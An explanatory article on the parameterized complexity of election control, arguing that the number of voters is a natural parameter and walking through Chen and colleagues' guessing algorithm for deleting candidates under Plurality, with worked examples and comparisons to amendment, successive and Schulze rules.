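# Election control with few voters: why the number of voters is a natural parameter, and when guessing each voter's contribution gives fast algorithms

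## Elections, control problems and what counts as a fast algorithm

Election control means changing who wins an election by changing who takes part in it. A committee chair might add a candidate who splits a rival's support, or find grounds to remove a strong candidate. The voters still vote sincerely. Many people believe that Ralph Nader's candidacy had this kind of effect on the 2000 US presidential election, drawing enough votes from Al Gore to let George Bush win.

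Researchers in computational social choice, a field that combines voting theory and computer science, study how much computation a controller needs. For most voting rules the problem is NP-hard in general, which roughly means that every known method can require a search that becomes impractically large as the election grows. But an election can grow by gaining either voters or candidates, and a committee of five choosing among 200 applications has many candidates but few voters. In *Elections with Few Voters*, Chen, Faliszewski and colleagues (2014) asked how much of the hardness remains in such elections.

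### Votes and voting rules

An election consists of m candidates and n voters. Each voter has a preference order, which ranks all the candidates from most to least liked. The following election has four candidates, a, b, d and p, and five voters.

| Voter | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d | p | a | b |
| 2 | d | a | b | p |
| 3 | p | a | b | d |
| 4 | a | p | b | d |
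| 5 | b | p | a | d |

A voting rule picks a winner from such a table. Under Plurality, each voter gives one point to the candidate she ranks first, and the candidate with the most points wins. Here d has two points and the other candidates have one each, so d wins. Under Veto, each voter vetoes the candidate she ranks last, and the candidate with the fewest vetoes wins. Three voters veto d, one vetoes b, one vetoes p and nobody vetoes a, so a wins.

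Under t-Approval, each voter gives a point to each of her top t candidates. With t = 2, p gets four points, a three, d two and b one, so p is the third different winner from the same five ballots.

t-Veto is the reverse of t-Approval, with each voter vetoing her bottom t candidates. Plurality is 1-Approval, and Veto is 1-Veto. When the number of candidates m is fixed, t-Veto is equivalent to (m − t)-Approval, because a voter who vetoes t candidates in effect approves the other m − t. In the table above, 2-Veto and 2-Approval give the same result. They can give different results once candidates are added or removed, because a 2-Approval voter still approves two candidates, while a 2-Veto voter in effect approves all but two. Other well-known rules, including Borda, Copeland and Maximin, use more of each ranking than its top or bottom.

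When candidates tie for first place, Chen and colleagues count all of them as winners, and this convention matters more than it may seem.

### Adding and deleting candidates

Suppose the controller wants p to win under Plurality and can delete some of the other candidates. Each voter still ranks the remaining candidates in the same order. Voter 5 ranks b first and p second, so if the controller deletes b, her point passes to p. Deleting b alone is enough for p to win, tied with d at two points each. If the controller also deletes a, voter 4's point passes to p as well, and p beats d by three points to two.

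In constructive control by deleting candidates, we are given an election, a preferred candidate p and a budget k, and we ask whether deleting at most k candidates can make p a winner.

In destructive control, the controller tries to keep a despised candidate d from winning, no matter who wins instead. The controller may not delete d, because that would make the problem trivial. In the example, one deletion is no longer enough. Whichever of a, b and p is deleted, d keeps two points and nobody gets more, so d still wins, if only in a tie. Deleting both a and b works, since p then has three points.

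In control by adding candidates, there are registered candidates, who already stand, and unregistered candidates, who could join them. The voters rank all of them, and the controller may add at most k unregistered candidates. Suppose there are two unregistered candidates, e and f. Voter 1 ranks e first, then f, then d and the rest as before. Voter 2 ranks e above d and f last. The other three voters rank e and f below everyone else.

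Adding e takes both of d's points, so destructive control succeeds, but p still does not win because e now leads with two points. Adding f instead takes only voter 1 from d, leaving all five candidates with one point each. Both p and d are winners in this tie, so constructive control succeeds and destructive control fails.

### Where the problems come from

John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick introduced these questions in 1992 in *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?*. *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2011) credits it with opening the study of control attacks. The 1992 paper considers only constructive control, under Plurality and Condorcet voting (where a candidate wins by beating every other in a head-to-head majority vote). It covers seven things a chair might do: add or delete candidates, add or delete voters, or split the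 candidates or the voters into groups in one of three ways. The paper calls a system immune to a type of control if the chair can never use it to turn a loser into the sole winner. Where control is possible, it calls the system vulnerable if an efficient algorithm can decide when, and resistant if deciding when is computationally hard. On this view, hardness is desirable because it hinders a chair who wants to change the result.

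Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2005) later introduced destructive control in *Anyone but Him*. They argue that it deserves separate study because a chair who would rather install a favourite may only be able to block someone. For example, Condorcet voting is immune or resistant to four of the seven kinds of constructive control, but vulnerable to the destructive version of all four.

Under Plurality, control by adding or deleting voters is easy and control by adding or deleting candidates is hard, whether the chair's aim is constructive or destructive.

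These older papers differ from Chen and colleagues in how they handle ties. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick required the favourite to win alone, and Hemaspaandra and colleagues count destructive control as a success if d does not win alone. In the five-voter example, making p a winner took one deletion and keeping d from winning took two. Under the older definitions, making p the sole winner takes two deletions and keeping d from being the sole winner takes one. The older version of control by adding candidates also sets no limit on how many may be added. Results under the two sets of definitions are therefore closely related, but a number from one may not hold under the other.

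All this work assumes that the controller knows every vote in advance. Hemaspaandra and colleagues defend this assumption partly as realistic, since in a university department, for example, most people know where everyone stands after long discussion. They also argue that complete information is a special case of a model that allows any amount of information, so a problem that is hard for a fully informed controller stays hard in any natural model that also allows for uncertainty. This second argument applies only to hardness results. A fast algorithm that needs the exact rankings may be of little use to a controller who has to estimate them.

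### What NP-hardness means

Computer scientists judge an algorithm by how its worst-case number of steps grows with the length of the input. They call it efficient if the growth is polynomial, meaning that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the length, such as its square or cube.

A proposed solution to a control problem is quick to check under the rules above. If someone claims that p can win after deleting three candidates, she can name the three, and anyone can remove them from each ranking and recount. Control problems under these rules therefore belong to NP, the class of problems where every "yes" answer has a short certificate, here the list of deleted candidates, that is quick to check.

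The obvious way to find the certificate is to try all the possible ones, which takes exponential time, as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) remark of NP problems in general in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. With 200 candidates and a budget of ten, the controller could delete about 2·10^16 different sets of rivals. With no limit on the budget, there are 2^199 sets, or about 8·10^59.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP translates into it efficiently. An efficient algorithm for one NP-hard problem would therefore give efficient algorithms for every problem in NP, including many scheduling, routing and packing problems for which researchers have found none in decades of work. Whether such an algorithm exists is the open question of P versus NP, where P is the class of problems with polynomial-time algorithms. Most researchers expect the two classes to differ, but nobody has proved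 it.

However, NP-hardness only describes the worst case. A problem can be NP-hard even if most of its inputs, or all inputs of some restricted kind, are easy. NP-hardness is also a coarse way to compare problems. Chen and colleagues note that candidate control is NP-complete (NP-hard and in NP) under both Plurality and Veto, whether it is constructive or destructive and whether candidates are added or deleted, so all eight problems get the same classification.

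### Measuring with two numbers

Parameterized complexity theory classifies problems more finely by measuring running time against a second number, the parameter, as well as the length of the input. Here the parameter is n, the number of voters. The hope is that any unavoidable blow-up in running time will depend only on n, so that the running time stays manageable when n is small.

Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* illustrates the difference with two problems about networks of points and links. Vertex Cover asks for at most h points such that every link has a chosen point at one of its ends. If a link has no chosen point yet, one of its two ends must be in the solution, so an algorithm can pick any such link and try each end in turn. After h choices it can add no more points, so there are at most 2^h combinations to try, however large the network is. Clique asks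 for h points that are all linked to one another. The plain method is to check every group of h points, which takes on the order of N^h steps in a network of N points, so the size of the network is now the base of the exponential.

A problem with parameter n is fixed-parameter tractable, or FPT, if some algorithm solves it in time f(n) times a polynomial in the input size, where the degree of the polynomial does not depend on n. The function f may grow arbitrarily fast. A problem is in XP if it has a polynomial-time algorithm for each fixed n. Here the degree may rise with n, as it does in m^n.

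Under both definitions, an algorithm runs in polynomial time once the number of voters is constant, but the running times they allow can be very different. Chen and colleagues give an algorithm for one control problem that takes on the order of 2^n·m·n steps, and one for others that takes on the order of m^n·m·n. The table compares these two expressions for m = 200 candidates, on a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

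| Voters | 2^n·m·n steps | Time | m^n·m·n steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,800 | 5 microseconds | 4.8·10^9 | 5 seconds |
| 5 | 32,000 | 32 microseconds | 3.2·10^14 | 4 days |
| 10 | 2 million | 2 milliseconds | 2·10^26 | 6.5 billion years |
| 20 | 4.2 billion | 4 seconds | 4.2·10^49 | out of reach |

With ten voters, the two columns differ by a factor of 10^20, and adding candidates widens the gap. Going from 200 to 400 candidates doubles the work in the FPT column but, with ten voters, multiplies the work in the XP column by 2,048. An XP algorithm is still useful for a panel of three, but for a panel of ten it is only of theoretical interest.

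An FPT algorithm is not necessarily fast either, since f can be very large. The running time of one algorithm by Chen and colleagues includes the factor (3^n)^(3^n), which is already about 4·10^38 for three voters. An FPT result does establish that the number of candidates is not the cause of such running times.

### Evidence that no FPT algorithm exists

W[1]-hardness is the usual evidence that a problem has no FPT algorithm. W[1] is the class of parameterized problems that translate into Clique, parameterized by clique size. The translation must run in FPT time, and the new parameter may depend only on the old one. A problem is W[1]-hard if Clique, and hence every problem in W[1], translates into it under the same conditions. Showing that a control problem is W[1]-hard therefore means turning a question about a clique of size h into an election in which the number of voters depends only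 on h, not on the size of the network. An FPT algorithm for the control problem would then give one for Clique.

The assumption that Clique has no such algorithm is called FPT ≠ W[1]. Like P ≠ NP, it is unproved, and Molter compares its role in parameterized theory to that of P ≠ NP in the ordinary theory. Molter still relies on it, even though the stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted in October 2026.

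Many problems, including Clique, are both W[1]-hard and in XP. The two properties are compatible because W[1]-hardness limits how good an algorithm can be, while membership in XP means that an algorithm of a certain quality exists.

Para-NP-hardness is worse than either. A problem is para-NP-hard if it is NP-hard for some constant value of the parameter. The textbook example is colouring a network so that no two linked points share a colour. This is NP-hard with three colours, so taking the number of colours as the parameter does not help. Similarly, a control problem that is NP-hard with ten voters is para-NP-hard when the parameter is the number of voters. It cannot be in XP unless P = NP, because an XP algorithm would solve the ten-voter case in polynomial time.

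Chen and colleagues sort their control problems by these notions into four grades.

| Grade | What it means when voters are few |
|---|---|
| In P | Efficient for any number of voters |
| FPT | The explosion depends on the number of voters only |
| W[1]-hard, but in XP | Polynomial for each fixed number of voters, with a degree that presumably has to grow |
| Para-NP-hard | Hard even for some constant number of voters |

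### Guessing

Researchers in this field often write "we guess" when they describe an algorithm. Guessing an unknown part of the solution means testing every possibility for it, so no luck is involved. If a solution exists, one of the guesses agrees with it and passes the test. If every guess fails, the answer is no.

The running time is therefore the number of possible guesses multiplied by the time it takes to test one, which gives the two running times in the table. Under Plurality, if the algorithm guesses which voters will end up giving their point to p, there are 2^n possibilities, because each voter either does or does not. If it guesses which candidate each voter will end up voting for, there are m^n, because each voter could end up with any of the m candidates. In the five-voter election, these are 32 and 1,024 possibilities, and either number is trivial for a computer. With ten voters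 and 200 candidates, they are 1,024 and about 10^23.

Guessing every voter's final choice takes more time than guessing only which voters will support p, but it leaves less to work out afterwards. Once every choice is fixed, it is easy to read off from the rankings which candidates must be deleted or added to produce those choices, then check whether the budget covers the changes and whether p wins. If the algorithm guesses only p's supporters, the other voters' points remain undecided and could still lift a rival above p. This smaller guess therefore gives a fast algorithm only if there is also a quick way to keep rivals from finishing above p.

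## Why count the voters rather than the candidates

A method that is fast for few voters is useful only if some elections have few voters and many candidates, and Chen and colleagues give examples of such elections. A university hiring committee has a handful of members but may receive hundreds of applications for one post, and its members will probably settle their differences by a vote at some point. A group planning a holiday together rarely has more than a dozen people, but in principle it can pick anything that travel agents, hotels and airlines offer. Chen and colleagues expect that people will soon leave such choices to personal software agents that negotiate for them.

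In the remaining example, the voters are search engines. A meta-search engine sends a query to several ordinary search engines and combines their rankings of web pages into one. The web pages are the candidates, so there may be five voters and many thousands of candidates.

### Shortlists and predictable votes

In all three cases, someone shortens the list before the real decision. The committee throws out most applications, for example those with too few journal publications. The holiday group drops places that are too expensive, or seaside resorts if everyone wants to hike in the mountains. Search engines leave out pages that look irrelevant. Nobody finds this suspicious, so it is a good opportunity for control. A committee member can propose a cut-off that removes the applicants who stand in her favourite's way. Later she can ask the committee to reconsider an applicant it has dropped,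 because that applicant would draw support from a rival.

Members of a small group also tend to know each other well enough to predict each other's votes, so the assumption that the controller knows every ranking is more plausible here than in a national election.

However, these examples fit the model imperfectly, because it needs every voter to rank all the candidates, and few committee members could rank 200 applicants from first to last. *Controlling Borda Elections by Adding or Deleting either Votes or Candidates* (Zhou, Wang and Guo, 2024) therefore also studies ballots on which each voter ranks at most t candidates and leaves the rest tied at the bottom. Under Borda, each voter gives a candidate one point for every other candidate ranked lower. The paper finds that making a favourite win under this rule by adding or deleting candidates stays NP-hard even with t = 2.

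Their result allows any number of voters, though. If five committee members each rank only three applicants, at most 15 applicants appear across all the ballots, and the rest are interchangeable. A controller could try all 2^15 = 32,768 sets of named applicants and, for each set, every possible number of unnamed ones. Candidate control with few voters is therefore difficult only when the ballots are long. Search engines routinely produce long rankings, so the meta-search engine is the best fit among the three examples.

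The model also has a single controller, while in a real committee several members may try to shape the shortlist at once. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the control problems leave out this game between the members, but say that a member who solves such a problem still learns what she could achieve and, if the problem is tractable, how to achieve it.

### The case for counting candidates

The word "election" makes most people think of a presidential election, with a few candidates and millions of voters. Chen and colleagues suggest this as one reason researchers had paid so little attention to elections with few voters. In a presidential election with n voters and m candidates, an algorithm that takes 2^n steps is useless, while one that takes 2^m steps may finish immediately.

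In *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting Are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control*, Hemaspaandra, Lavaee and Menton (2012) call the number of candidates "the most natural" parameter and only briefly discuss the number of voters, which they say is also natural to study. Kellerhals, Korenwein and colleagues (2017) also focus on few candidates in *On the Computational Complexity of Variants of Combinatorial Voter Control in Elections*, because real-world elections typically have few. One of their co-authors, Jiehua Chen, is also the first author of *Elections with Few Voters*, so even researchers who argue for the number of voters do not always use it.

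The two views are compatible, since they concern different elections. However common hiring committees are, one reason to prefer n for candidate control is that the problem is easy when there are few candidates. If an election has only eight candidates, a controller who wants to delete some of them has at most 2^7 = 128 sets to consider, and a computer can try them all. Political elections, though they may well be the most important ones, therefore pose no hard computational problem for someone who wants to change their short candidate lists.

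According to Chen and colleagues, only one paper before 2015, by Betzler and Uhlmann, had studied a control problem with the number of voters as the parameter. It dealt with Copeland voting, which scores candidates by their head-to-head wins. Brandt and colleagues showed in 2013 that, for some voting rules, even finding the winner is NP-hard with a constant number of voters.

Use of the parameter has since grown. Chen and colleagues point to three later papers that found FPT algorithms. Misra and colleagues used n to study Minimax Approval Voting, which picks a committee that leaves the least satisfied voter as satisfied as possible. Faliszewski and colleagues used it to study rules that choose a committee by adding up points, and Bredereck and colleagues used it to study a form of bribery in committee elections. Two of these papers share authors with *Elections with Few Voters*, so the three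 alone are weak evidence of wider interest. But by 2024 Zhou and colleagues, who had no part in that work, gave n its own column alongside m and k in their summary of known results on Borda.

### What each parameter makes easy

With m as the parameter, candidate control is simple for any voting rule whose winner is quick to compute. The algorithm tries every set of candidates the controller could add or delete and computes the winner each time. There are at most 2^m such sets, so the problem is FPT. For adding candidates, Hemaspaandra, Lavaee and Menton note that only the unregistered candidates need to be few, since the controller chooses only among those.

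Voter control with few candidates takes more thought, because there may be millions of voters and far too many sets of them to try. But voters with the same ranking are interchangeable, and three candidates allow only six different rankings. A controller who wants to delete voters therefore only has to decide how many of each of the six kinds to delete. These six unknown whole numbers have to satisfy a few conditions:

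- None of them is negative or larger than the number of voters of that kind.
- They add up to at most k.
- After the deletions, p has at least as many points as each rival.

Under a rule such as Borda, each condition is a linear inequality, so together they form an integer linear program. Lenstra's theorem gives an FPT algorithm for such programs when the parameter is the number of unknowns. With m candidates there are m! possible rankings, so the number of unknowns depends only on m, however many people vote.

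Some rules have winning conditions that are harder to write as inequalities. For two of these rules, Hemaspaandra, Lavaee and Menton list every pattern of head-to-head results that would make p win and solve one integer program per pattern. The number of patterns also depends only on m.

Yang's *Election Attacks with Few Candidates* (2014) extended such results to a large family of rules, including Copeland, Maximin and every rule that gives points for positions in the ranking, such as Borda. For all of these rules, the 22 standard types of control are FPT in m. The 22 types come from 11 ways of changing an election, seven acting on the candidates and four on the votes, each with a constructive and a destructive version.

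These algorithms are mostly of theoretical interest. Five candidates already give 120 unknowns, and ten give 3.6 million. Hemaspaandra, Lavaee and Menton say that their closely related algorithm for changing votes has a constant factor too large for practical use.

The budget k is another natural choice of parameter, because adding or deleting a candidate or voter takes effort. A small budget reduces the number of possibilities. With 200 candidates and k = 3, there are only about 1.3 million sets of three rivals to delete. But with m candidates, the number of sets grows roughly like m^k, so trying them all gives an XP algorithm, not an FPT one. For most control problems, there is evidence that nothing much better exists.

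*Parameterized Control Complexity in Fallback Voting* (Erdélyi and Fellows, 2010) gives a typical example. In fallback voting, each voter approves some of the candidates and ranks those she approves. Counting starts with each voter's top approved candidate, then adds her second, then her third, and so on, until at least one candidate has approvals from more than half of the voters. If several candidates reach a majority at the same stage, the one with the most approvals wins.

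Erdélyi and Fellows show that adding or deleting candidates is W[2]-hard with k as the parameter, whether the aim is to make a candidate win (constructive control) or to stop one from winning (destructive control). W[2] contains W[1], so W[2]-hardness is at least as strong a sign as W[1]-hardness that no FPT algorithm exists. Adding or deleting voters is also W[2]-hard for constructive control, but it is in P for destructive control.

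The proof for adding candidates starts from Dominating Set, the W[2]-complete problem of finding k points in a network of N points such that every other point is linked to at least one of them. The proof turns the network into an election with 2N + 1 voters, N of whom stand for the points. Each point also has an unregistered candidate.

The controller wants a candidate w to win alone, but at the deciding stage another candidate, c, has more approvals. Adding a point's candidate pushes c down one place on the ballots of that point and its neighbours, so c no longer gets those approvals in time. For w to win alone, c must lose all N of these approvals, so every point must either have its own candidate in the election or be linked to a point that does. The controller can therefore succeed by adding k candidates exactly when k points dominate the network.

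This construction uses more voters as the network grows. It shows that a small budget alone does not make the problem easy, but it leaves open whether having few voters does.

The table compares the three parameters for control by adding or deleting.

| Parameter | Candidate control | Voter control |
|---|---|---|
| Number of candidates, m | FPT: try all sets of candidates | Usually FPT, by integer programming |
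| Budget, k | Mostly W[1]- or W[2]-hard | Often W[1]- or W[2]-hard when the aim is constructive |
| Number of voters, n | From P to para-NP-hard, depending on the rule and the type of control | FPT: try all sets of voters |

Constructive control under Borda follows this pattern closely. Zhou and colleagues list four problems: adding voters, deleting voters, adding candidates and deleting candidates. All four are NP-hard in general, FPT in m and W[2]-hard in k. Their complexity differs only when the parameter is n, the number of voters. The two voter problems are then FPT, while the two candidate problems are para-NP-hard.

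### Trying every set of voters

Voter control is easy with few voters for the same reason that candidate control is easy with few candidates. Hemaspaandra, Lavaee and Menton prove this for Schulze voting and ranked pairs, which are more complicated than the rules discussed so far. Organisations such as Debian and the Wikimedia Foundation use the Schulze rule.

Both rules start from the margins of head-to-head contests. Suppose nine voters rank three candidates.

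| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | a, b, c |
| 2 | b, c, a |
| 3 | c, a, b |

Seven voters prefer a to b and two prefer b to a, so a beats b by 5. Similarly, b beats c by 3, and c beats a by 1. Every candidate loses to another, so the head-to-head results alone do not give a winner.

The Schulze rule also uses indirect wins. A path from one candidate to another is a chain of head-to-head contests, and its strength is the smallest margin in it. The path from a through b to c has strength 3, because the margins are 5 and 3. The strongest path from c back to a is the direct one, with strength 1. A candidate wins if, for each rival, her strongest path to the rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest path back. Here a is the only winner.

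Ranked pairs builds a ranking by going through the contests from largest margin to smallest. It places a above b, then b above c. It then ignores c's win over a because a is already ranked above c, so a wins here too.

Suppose the controller wants c to win under the Schulze rule and can delete one voter. If she deletes one of the four voters who rank a first, a beats b by 4, b beats c by 2, and c beats a by 2. The strongest paths between a and c then have strength 2 in both directions, as do those between b and c, so c wins, tied with a. Under ranked pairs, the same deletion makes b's margin over c equal to c's margin over a, so the tie-breaking rule decides whether a or c wins.

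The algorithm of Hemaspaandra, Lavaee and Menton solves such problems in general by trying to delete every set of voters that the budget allows and computing the winner each time. With n voters there are at most 2^n sets, or 512 in the example, and each takes polynomial time to check. There are at most 4,096 sets with 12 voters and about a million with 20. The argument applies to any voting rule whose winner is quick to compute, including Plurality, Veto, Borda, Copeland and Maximin.

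The same method works when the controller splits the voters into two groups. Each group first holds its own election with all the candidates. The winners then meet in a final in which everybody votes. In one version of the problem, all candidates who tie for first in their group go through to the final, and in the other, none of them does.

Splitting the voters into two groups can change the winner without adding or deleting any voters or candidates. In the five-voter election from the previous section, d wins under Plurality with two points. If the controller puts voter 3 in a group of her own, p wins that group and d wins the other. Voters 3, 4 and 5 prefer p to d, so p wins the final by three votes to two.

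There are 2^(n−1) ways to split n voters into two groups, since swapping the groups' names changes nothing. That is 16 ways for five voters and 512 for ten. Checking each split takes three winner computations, one for each group and one for the final. Control by splitting the voters is therefore also FPT in n.

### Which voters have to be few

When the controller can add voters, some voters are already registered and others are unregistered voters she could bring in. The algorithm above tries every set of unregistered voters. According to Hemaspaandra, Lavaee and Menton, it is enough for the number of unregistered voters to be small for this to be fast, however many voters are registered. With 20 unregistered voters, there are about a million sets to try, even if a million people are already registered.

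The reverse does not hold. If five voters are registered and the controller may add up to five more from a pool of 1,000, the final election has at most ten voters, but there are about 8·10^12 ways to choose five recruits. *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (Yang, 2025) gives strong evidence that, for the amendment procedure, no cleverer method can exploit the small size of the final election. This procedure is common in parliaments, including those of the United States, the United Kingdom, Finland and Switzerland.

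The amendment procedure considers the candidates in a fixed order, called the agenda. In a parliament, the candidates are usually versions of a bill. The first candidate faces the second in a majority vote, the winner faces the third, and so on. The winner of the last vote wins the election.

Yang's proof starts from a relative of Dominating Set. Given a network of red and blue points, the problem is to decide whether h blue points can be chosen so that every red point is linked to at least one of them. This problem is W[2]-complete with h as the parameter. The proof constructs an election with a candidate for each red point, a candidate q who comes first on the agenda, and the favourite p, who comes last. There are h + 3 registered voters, among whom q beats every other candidate. Each blue point has one unregistered voter, and the controller may add up to h of these voters.

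If a red candidate replaces q, p cannot win, because the red candidates beat p whichever h voters the controller adds. For p to win, q therefore has to survive against all the red candidates and then lose to p in the last vote.

All the unregistered voters prefer p to q, so adding h of them lets p beat q in the last vote. But adding them could also make q lose an earlier contest. Among the registered voters, h + 1 prefer q to any given red candidate and two do not. With h more voters, a majority is h + 2, so q needs at least one new supporter against each red candidate. The voter for a blue point prefers q to exactly the red candidates whose points are linked to hers. Hence p can win exactly when the h chosen blue points cover all the red ones.

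The final election has only 2h + 3 voters, while the pool of unregistered voters can be as large as the network. An algorithm that was FPT in the number of registered and added voters would therefore solve a W[2]-complete problem in FPT time. So for voter control, n has to include all unregistered voters, even those who are never added.

### Candidate control under amendment and successive voting

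When n is small, any change to the candidates takes effect on only a few ballots, but the controller has just as many changes to choose from. A committee of five with 200 applicants has as many possible shortlists as a committee of 500. Whether an algorithm can exploit the small number of ballots depends on the voting rule. The number of voters is therefore an informative parameter for candidate control, where Chen and colleagues found all four grades of difficulty among a few well-known rules.

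Yang's study extends the question to rules with an agenda, including the amendment procedure and the successive procedure. Many European parliaments use the successive procedure, including those of Germany, Denmark and the Czech Republic. Voters consider the candidates one at a time in agenda order, and the first candidate whom a majority of voters prefer to all the later candidates wins.

In the earlier five-voter election, with the agenda p, a, b, d, p wins under the amendment procedure because it beats each of the others by three votes to two. Under the successive procedure, p fails first, because only voter 3 ranks it above all the others. Candidate a fails next, because only voters 3 and 4 support it. Then b wins, because voters 3, 4 and 5 prefer it to d. Deleting any two of the other candidates makes p win under this procedure, but deleting only one does not.

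The study also includes full-amendment, a stricter form of the amendment procedure. Its winner is the first candidate on the agenda who beats every later candidate head to head. A different majority may support her against each later candidate, whereas the successive procedure requires one majority that prefers her to all of them.

Yang notes that control by adding or deleting voters is FPT in n under all three procedures. The results for candidate control, in the next table, vary more. "Open" means that in March 2025 nobody knew whether the problem was FPT in n.

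| Procedure | Add, constructive | Delete, constructive | Add, destructive | Delete, destructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | P | P | P | P |
| Full-amendment | Open | P | P | P |
| Successive | Open | Open | Open | Open |

All five open problems are NP-hard in general, and Yang shows that each is W[1]- or W[2]-hard with k as the parameter. For the successive procedure, adding candidates to make p win is W[2]-hard in k even with only two registered candidates, and adding candidates to stop d from winning is W[2]-hard in k even when d is the only registered candidate.

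Under the successive procedure, a simple guess only partly solves the problem of deleting candidates to make p win. An algorithm can guess which majority will prefer p to all the candidates after her on the agenda, and with n voters there are at most 2^n possibilities. It must then delete every later candidate whom somebody in that majority prefers to p. But each deletion may help a candidate who comes before p on the agenda, by removing a rival who had kept her from a majority. The algorithm must then either delete that earlier candidate too or keep enough later candidates to block her, and the guess does not determine which.

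## Deleting candidates under Plurality: guessing who will vote for the favourite

Under the successive procedure, the controller still has decisions to make after guessing a majority. But when the goal is to make p win under Plurality by deleting candidates, the right guess determines all the remaining decisions. Chen and colleagues solve this problem in time O(m·n·2^n), or at most a constant times m·n·2^n steps.

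Among the problems of constructive control by adding or deleting candidates under t-Approval and t-Veto, including Plurality and Veto, only deleting candidates under Plurality is in FPT. All the others are W[1]-hard.

### The algorithm

The algorithm guesses which voters will vote for p after the deletions. Call this set of voters V' and the number of voters in it |V'|. With n voters there are 2^n possible sets, and the algorithm tries each of them as follows:

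1. For each voter in V', delete every candidate she prefers to p.
2. Count the points. If some rival has more than |V'| points, delete that rival and count again, until no rival is over this limit.
3. If there were at most k deletions in total, answer yes. Otherwise, try the next set.

If every set fails, the answer is no.

Step 1 makes everyone in V' vote for p, and step 2 removes the rivals who would still finish ahead of p. Step 2 may need several rounds, because a deleted rival's voters then vote for their next choice and may push another rival over the limit.

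### An example with five voters

Suppose the controller may delete two candidates, so k = 2, and the voters rank the candidates like this:

| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | a | p | b | c | d |
| v2 | a | p | c | b | d |
| v3 | b | d | c | a | p |
| v4 | b | d | a | c | p |
| v5 | b | c | d | a | p |

At first b wins with three points, a has two, and p has none.

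If the guess is {v1, v2}, step 1 deletes only a, because both voters prefer only a to p. The limit is now two points and b has three, so step 2 deletes b. Then v3 and v4 vote for d, and v5 votes for c.

| | p | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| After deleting a | 2 | – | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| After deleting b as well | 2 | – | – | 1 | 2 |

No rival has more than two points, and two deletions are within the budget. The algorithm answers yes, and p wins in a tie with d.

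This works only because v5 disagrees with v3 and v4 about second place. If all three ranked d second, d would have three points after b's deletion and would have to be deleted too. The three votes would then pass together to another candidate, and step 2 would continue until only p was left.

The guess {v1} sets the limit at one point. Step 1 deletes a, and step 2 deletes b as before. But d's two points now exceed the limit, so step 2 deletes d as well. That leaves c with three points, so step 2 deletes c too. This makes four deletions, and the algorithm rejects the guess.

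v1 cannot be p's only supporter, because deleting candidate a also gives p the vote of v2. The algorithm does not need to check for this, since it tries {v1, v2} separately.

The other 30 guesses also fail, so only one of the 32 fits the budget. Any guess that includes v3, v4 or v5 requires four deletions in step 1, because these voters rank p last. The guess {v2} fails in the same way as {v1}. The empty guess sets the limit at zero, so every rival must be deleted.

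A single deletion would not have been enough. Deleting c or d changes nobody's vote. Deleting a gives p two points, but b still has three. Deleting b leaves p with no points.

Three deletions do not work either, because they leave p facing a single rival, and p would lose 5–0 to a and 3–2 to any of the others. So p can win after two deletions or four, but not after one or three. Since deleting more candidates does not always help p, it matters that the algorithm stops as soon as no rival is over the limit.

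### Why the algorithm is correct

If the algorithm answers yes, it has found a solution. Everyone in V' votes for p, so p has at least |V'| points. No rival has more than |V'| points, and the number of deletions is within the budget.

It remains to show that the algorithm finds a solution whenever there is one. Suppose p wins after the controller deletes some set D of at most k candidates. Let V' be the set of voters who vote for p after these deletions. The algorithm tries every set of voters, so it tries this one. With this guess, it only ever deletes members of D, for two reasons:

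- **Step 1.** Each voter in V' votes for p once the candidates in D are gone. Every candidate she prefers to p must therefore be in D.
- **Step 2.** Suppose that all the deletions so far are of members of D, and that some rival x has more than |V'| points. Deleting other candidates never lowers x's Plurality score, because a voter who ranks x first among the remaining candidates still does so when fewer remain. If x were not in D, x would therefore still have more than |V'| points after the controller deleted all of D. But p has exactly |V'| points then, so p would lose. Since p wins, x must be in D.

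The second argument applies to each deletion in step 2 in turn, so the algorithm deletes only candidates in D. It stops after at most k deletions and answers yes.

The proof also shows that the order of the deletions in step 2 does not matter, because any rival over the limit must eventually be deleted.

The algorithm can also find the smallest possible number of deletions. If D is a smallest solution, the algorithm deletes only members of D on the guess that matches D, and it cannot succeed with fewer deletions. The controller can therefore run all the guesses without a budget and keep the shortest successful list of deletions.

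Hemaspaandra and colleagues call a voting rule "certifiably vulnerable" to this kind of control if a polynomial-time algorithm can find the controller's best action as well as decide whether control is possible. For any fixed number of voters, this algorithm finds the best action in polynomial time.

The algorithm also adapts easily to the older convention, where p must win alone. Step 2 then deletes every rival with at least |V'| points, and the same proof works with this stricter limit. In the example, d would have to be deleted because it ties with p, and then c would too. Making p the sole winner therefore takes all four deletions, two more than making p a joint winner.

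### How long it takes

Each guess takes about m·n steps. As we delete candidates, each voter's vote only moves down her ranking, so it passes at most m places. The n votes together pass at most m·n places, however many rounds of deletions there are.

The number of guesses doubles with each additional voter. With 200 candidates and a billion steps a second, the algorithm takes just under two hours for 30 voters and more than three months for 40.

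The algorithm can often run faster by leaving out of every guess any voter who prefers more than k rivals to p, because winning her vote would require more than the k allowed deletions. In the example, this rules out v3, v4 and v5 and leaves four guesses.

Suppose a hiring committee has ten members and the controller may delete five applicants. A member can end up voting for p only if she ranks p in her top six. If only four members rank p that high, there are 16 guesses to try instead of 1,024.

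### Why two options per voter are enough

For each voter, the algorithm guesses only whether she will vote for p. If she will, that guess determines which candidates to delete on her account. If she will not, the algorithm deletes nobody on her account, but the guess is still useful because the guesses for all voters together determine p's final score, which is the most that any rival may have.

The algorithm does not need to guess whom the other voters will choose. In the example, deleting a and b showed that v3 and v4 would move on to d and v5 to c.

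This works because deleting other candidates cannot lower a rival's score, so the controller must delete any rival who has too many points. If she had another option, the algorithm would have to choose between them, and such choices could multiply from round to round. Such choices arise under Veto, where deleting other candidates can also weaken a rival, and when the controller adds candidates, since many different newcomers could take a rival's points.

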